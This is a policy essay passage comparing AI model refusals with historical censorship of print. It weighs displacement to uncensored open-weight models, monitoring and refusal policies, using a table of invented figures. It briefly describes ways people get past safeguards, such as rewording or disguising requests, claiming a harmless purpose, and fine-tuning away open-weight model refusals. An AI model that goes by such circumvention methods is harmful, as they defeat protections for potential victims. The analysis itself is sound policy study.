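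Eric Hartford, the creator of the Dolphin models, argues that because he owns his computer, a model running on it should answer when he wants, just as his toaster toasts when he wants. This is a better argument for letting people alter open-weight models than for making hosted models answer everything. A hosted model runs on the provider's computer, so by Hartford's reasoning the provider should decide what it does.

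OpenAI accepts part of the complaint. It does not want its models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, because the company would then be ruling on a very broad range of moral questions. It says it imposes rules that could limit intellectual freedom only where it believes they are necessary.

### The case for friction

Casper and colleagues write that, with enough data and further training, someone can undo the safeguards of any open-weight model. The practical aim is therefore to make harmful changes "sufficiently onerous" rather than impossible. The same reasoning applies to hosted models. A refusal can be worth having even if an expert gets around it in minutes, as long as enough other people give up.

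The best evidence for this view is the behaviour of people with only a casual interest. When Grok began altering photographs on request, it produced far more sexualised images of women than its users would plausibly have made with other tools. In Britain, pornography sites with age checks lost many visitors, while traffic to sites without checks stayed broadly stable.

Friction does much less to stop determined people. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The large hosted services all forbid such material, so most of the people who still make it are those whom refusals did not stop. This doesn't show how many others gave up, but it does show that total misuse can fall while the most serious misuse continues.

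Developers of open-weight models can also try to make the substitute less useful by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that a model with its refusals removed lacks the knowledge to help. Casper and colleagues find that filtering out a whole scientific field holds up fairly well against later tampering. Filtering does not hold up for simpler traits, such as toxicity or the tendency to refuse, and one attempt with OpenAI's gpt-oss had little effect. Friction reduces M, the number of acts that move, whereas filtering reduces k. Filtering is harder to apply to hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

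### Material that people can get elsewhere

OpenAI and Anthropic both accept for some requests, and reject for others, the argument that refusing is pointless if people can get the same thing elsewhere.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lets a model translate, summarise or reformat most restricted material that a user supplies, because someone who already has the text gains little from a new version. A user can upload an alumni directory, for example, and get back a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers. But the model must refuse to look up private information about people, even if it is already somewhere online. Finding someone's address among many web pages takes time, and a model that did the search would remove that obstacle. Information can therefore be "available elsewhere" whether the user already has it or would need a week to find it.

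Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tells the model to consider whether a request involves freely available information. It imagines 1,000 people asking which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed. Most are curious or want to avoid an accident, and the few with bad intentions would gain little, so Claude should probably answer. Claude should be more hesitant if someone asks for detailed instructions for making the gas at home. Anthropic gives a reason that does not depend on displacement. Providing the instructions without hesitation would be out of character for Claude, even if the user could find them elsewhere.

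OpenAI uses similar reasoning when a user states a criminal purpose. Its model may calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who is curious, but must refuse the same calculation if the user says they want to build one. The refusal withholds almost nothing, since anyone can find the formula in a school textbook, but OpenAI objects that helping would implicitly endorse the plan.

A Victorian bookseller might have refused to stock *Fanny Hill* for the same kind of reason, even knowing that a shop down the street sold it. The refusal could be justified even if every customer went to the other shop, so evidence about displacement can show what the refusal achieved but can't settle whether it was right.

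Anthropic tells Claude not to weigh harms against benefits for a few categories of request, including child sexual abuse material and mass-casualty weapons.

### Six effects seen in print

The table compares six effects of censorship on print with what has happened in AI.

| Effect | Print | AI | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to another jurisdiction or host | *I Modi* reappeared in Venice, and Paris supplied English readers | Models deleted from Civitai reappeared on Hugging Face | Well, and files move faster |
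| Move to a less visible channel | London dealers hid their stock and sold by post | Some people run uncensored models on private computers | Partly, since many refused users stay on hosted models |
| Disguise | Smugglers hid forbidden sheets among respectable ones | Attackers reword requests or claim a harmless purpose | Well, but the provider keeps a record |
| New forms at the edge of the rule | New York publishers sold racy novels that stopped short of explicit sex | Grok's users got leotards after X restricted bikinis | Well |
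| Publicity | Newspapers printed titles and addresses from obscenity cases | A refusal is private, though news reports and forums mention substitutes | Weakly |
| Concentration among a few suppliers | Dugdale and Duncombe took over much of London's trade | Three redistributors make half of the copies of uncensored models | In outcome, but probably not in cause |

Vergennes's order of 1783 hurt Swiss publishers because wholesalers needed wagons and papers, which model files do not need. Yet only about 10% of the files that Civitai deleted appeared on Hugging Face, so being easy to move does not mean that most files are moved.

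Disguise is the best documented of these effects in AI, partly because disguised requests stay in the provider's records. OpenAI tells its models to treat forbidden content in code or in another language the same as the plain version. That rule resembles a customs officer's search through a bale for the sheets of *Fanny Hill*. But a provider can reread a conversation after it learns what the user was doing, whereas the officer had no copy of a bale with hidden sheets once it had passed the border.

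When a request is close to the limit of what is allowed, the AI model now often writes a milder version itself. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and the model should decline to be explicit but still write the story, keeping the tension and leaving out the details. George Thompson's readers got much the same kind of story in the 1840s and 1850s, but they had to find and buy a different book. Getting a substitute immediately should keep some users from leaving, as the expurgated *Decameron* presumably kept some readers.

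Vague rules cause similar trouble in print and AI. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues examined the usage policies of eight AI companies and found that seven restricted hate speech, but only Mistral said precisely which groups its rule protected. None clearly exempted journalists or other particular users. Booksellers in 1857 also had to guess what counted as obscene. But an AI user can test the limit by asking, and risks far less than a bookseller did.

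The trade in obscene print and the distribution of uncensored models seem to have become concentrated for different reasons. Raids and legal costs favoured publishers who could afford to lose their stock, whereas a few redistributors dominate the copying of uncensored models because they have automated it. Investors have also begun to back large commercial sellers such as Venice, which now routes requests to more than 200 models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026). A company of that size is easier to regulate than a thousand hobbyists, and it has more to lose if its payment processors object.

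### Where the comparison fails

Obscenity law applied to every publisher in the country, and a dealer who broke it could go to prison. An AI company's refusal applies only to its own product, and a refused user usually loses an account at worst. Selling uncensored models is legal in many places, so suppliers can advertise openly and charge low prices, whereas smugglers charged extra for the risk. The word "underground" is a poor description of a company worth a billion dollars, though it describes a model running on a private computer reasonably well.

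This should make displacement easier than it was in print. But a refused user may find another mainstream model that will answer, in which case the activity stays on monitored services. Or the user may switch apps and meet the same refusal, because both apps may run on the same model. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a study by the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, points out that a model's refusal to criticise a government can affect every product that relies on it.

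A book is also a finished text, so a customer who could not buy *The Lustful Turk* in one shop could buy the same text in another. A model makes new material on request, so a user who switches to another model gets whatever that model can produce. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) defines the help a strong model gives an attacker as the share of harmful tasks the attacker can complete with its help, minus the share a weak model without safeguards could complete alone.

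Suppose, hypothetically, that a strong model would complete 60% of a set of harmful tasks and the weak one 20%. An attacker who switches then does a third as much harm, so k is about 0.33. Even if every attacker switched, total harm would fall by two thirds. If a better open-weight model later completes 45% of the same tasks, k rises to 0.75 and most of that benefit disappears, although the refusal policy has not changed.

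*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that open models trail closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Casper and colleagues estimate 6 to 12 months, and AISI's cyber tests of July 2026 suggest roughly 4 to 7. These figures measure different abilities, so they do not form a precise trend, but each implies that refusals soon lose much of their value for any given task. By then the newest closed models can do harder tasks, and refusals still limit access to those. Book bans did not lose their value in this way, because a rival edition of *Fanny Hill* was a full substitute from the day it appeared.

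The harm is different too. Reading *Fanny Hill* injured nobody, though Lord Campbell thought such books corrupted their readers. Some flash papers were used to blackmail real people, but censors were mainly trying to prevent offence and corruption. Some AI misuse has identifiable victims, such as a woman in a faked sexual image or a company that loses its customers' data. If refusals prevent half of such images, the women who would have appeared in them are better off, even if the other half are made elsewhere. A Victorian censor who suppressed half the copies of a novel had a much weaker claim to have helped anyone.

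That argument does not cover all sexual material. A story about fictional adults is much closer to *Fanny Hill* than to a faked photograph of a neighbour, so the objections to Victorian censorship largely apply to it.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. Censors could not recall every book either, but they could seize the printing plates, and the remaining copies, unlike model files, wore out. People do lose interest in older models as better ones appear, and Casper and colleagues add that hosts can make a model much less accessible by removing it.

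Özcan and colleagues would therefore put the main decision before release. More capable models would undergo more testing, and developers would widen access only after showing that the risks are manageable. This resembles the licensing of books more than prosecution after publication. It has a similar weakness, because one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The licence attached to a model does not solve the problem, since the company can do little to enforce it once people have the file. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

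### Refusing and monitoring are separate choices

A refusal blocks an answer, while monitoring gives the provider a record of who asked and what they did next. A provider can do either without the other. OpenAI separates the two because a model often lacks the context to judge whether someone is misusing it. The company may block requests, look for unusual activity or respond to reports without changing how the model would answer. Anthropic likewise tells Claude that it is not the last line of defence, because the company and its business customers can have their own safeguards.

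This allows a model to answer some doubtful requests. OpenAI lets its models tell a shopkeeper about common shoplifting methods, although a thief could pose as a shopkeeper to get the same answer. It logs these exchanges and treats the thief's conduct as human misuse, which may lead to action against the account.

Print censors had partial versions of these choices. In France, a tacit permission let a book circulate with the government's knowledge, and the British Museum's Private Case was a form of graded access. But officials mostly dealt with authors, publishers and dealers, and seldom knew who had bought a particular book, let alone what the buyer had asked for and been refused.

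A provider that logs refusals can learn about users' intentions from how they respond. Someone who makes one questionable request and stops when refused may have been curious, while someone who rewords it ten times is probably determined to get an answer. If the model had answered the first request, the two would have looked the same. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues also favour judging a user's whole history, because requests that look harmless individually can serve a harmful purpose together.

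The provider loses this information when the user leaves. Closing an account has a similar effect unless the person returns and the provider recognises them. For example, Anthropic's ban on the consultant working for Mali left the company unable to see the finished platform, which ran on local models.

Logging can drive people away too, and may have been one reason players left AI Dungeon. Venice sells privacy alongside permissiveness. Axios reported that it promises not to store questions, and that the computers answering them don't receive the sender's identity. So a hosted model isn't necessarily monitored. A log also helps only if someone reads it and acts. The hacker whom Uren described kept getting help from two monitored models.

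### Four policies compared

The break-even formula can compare policies if it also counts the acts that continue on the hosted model. Suppose that 1,000 people ask a hosted model for help with something harmful, and that each would do one unit of harm if the model answered and nobody intervened. If H acts still succeed on the hosted model and M succeed elsewhere, total harm is H + kM. The policy removes R = 1,000 − H acts from the hosted model, so it reduces total harm as long as k is below R/M.

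All the figures below are invented. They assume that:

- When the provider answers and logs, it stops 200 people before they do harm, and 50 leave because they dislike the monitoring.
- When it refuses and logs, 150 succeed by rewording their requests, 300 move elsewhere and 550 stop.
- Graded access has the same effect, except that 20 of the 300 who would have moved get hold of an approved user's access instead.
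- When it refuses and immediately bans, only 50 succeed on the hosted model, but 450 move, because someone who loses an account needs another chatbot for ordinary tasks as well.

The last column assumes a further 1,000 lawful requests on the same subjects.

| Policy | H | M | Break-even k | Harm if k = 1 | Harm if k = 2 | Harm if k = 4 | Lawful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
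| Answer and log | 750 | 50 | 5.0 | 800 | 850 | 950 | 0 |
| Refuse and log | 150 | 300 | 2.8 | 450 | 750 | 1,350 | 120 |
| Graded access | 170 | 280 | 3.0 | 450 | 730 | 1,290 | 40 |
| Refuse and ban | 50 | 450 | 2.1 | 500 | 950 | 1,850 | 120 |

A high break-even value means only that a policy is unlikely to do worse than answering everyone without monitoring. Answering and logging has the highest break-even value, but at k = 1 it allows nearly twice as much harm as refusing and logging.

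A provider choosing between two policies should compare them directly. Refusing and logging leads to 600 fewer harmful acts on the hosted model than answering and logging, but 250 more elsewhere, so it is the better policy if k is below 600/250, or 2.4. Its break-even value against doing nothing is higher, at 2.8. If k is between 2.4 and 2.8, a critic could accept that refusing is better than doing nothing and still prefer answering with good monitoring.

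The result depends heavily on how good the monitoring is. At k = 2, a provider that answered everyone would have to stop 300 people instead of 200 to do as well as one that refused. That is almost a third of the 950 who stayed, and the flags in Uren's case suggest a provider could stop far fewer. The provider also needs time to intervene. It may have time to stop a fraud that takes weeks to prepare, but monitoring cannot prevent harm that the answer itself does, as when the answer is a sexual image of a child.

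In this example, immediate bans do worse than refusing and logging unless k is below about 0.67. Bans make more sense when the substitute is much weaker, or when the provider already has enough evidence that watching longer would add little. OpenAI's temporary suspensions for requests that sexualise children fall between these two policies.

Graded access prevents about as much harm here as refusing everyone, and it turns away a third as many lawful requests. This result assumes that each of the 20 stolen accounts does one unit of harm. If a thief with an approved account could do much more damage than an ordinary user, say ten units, the total at k = 2 would rise from 730 to 910, and the provider would have done better to refuse everyone.
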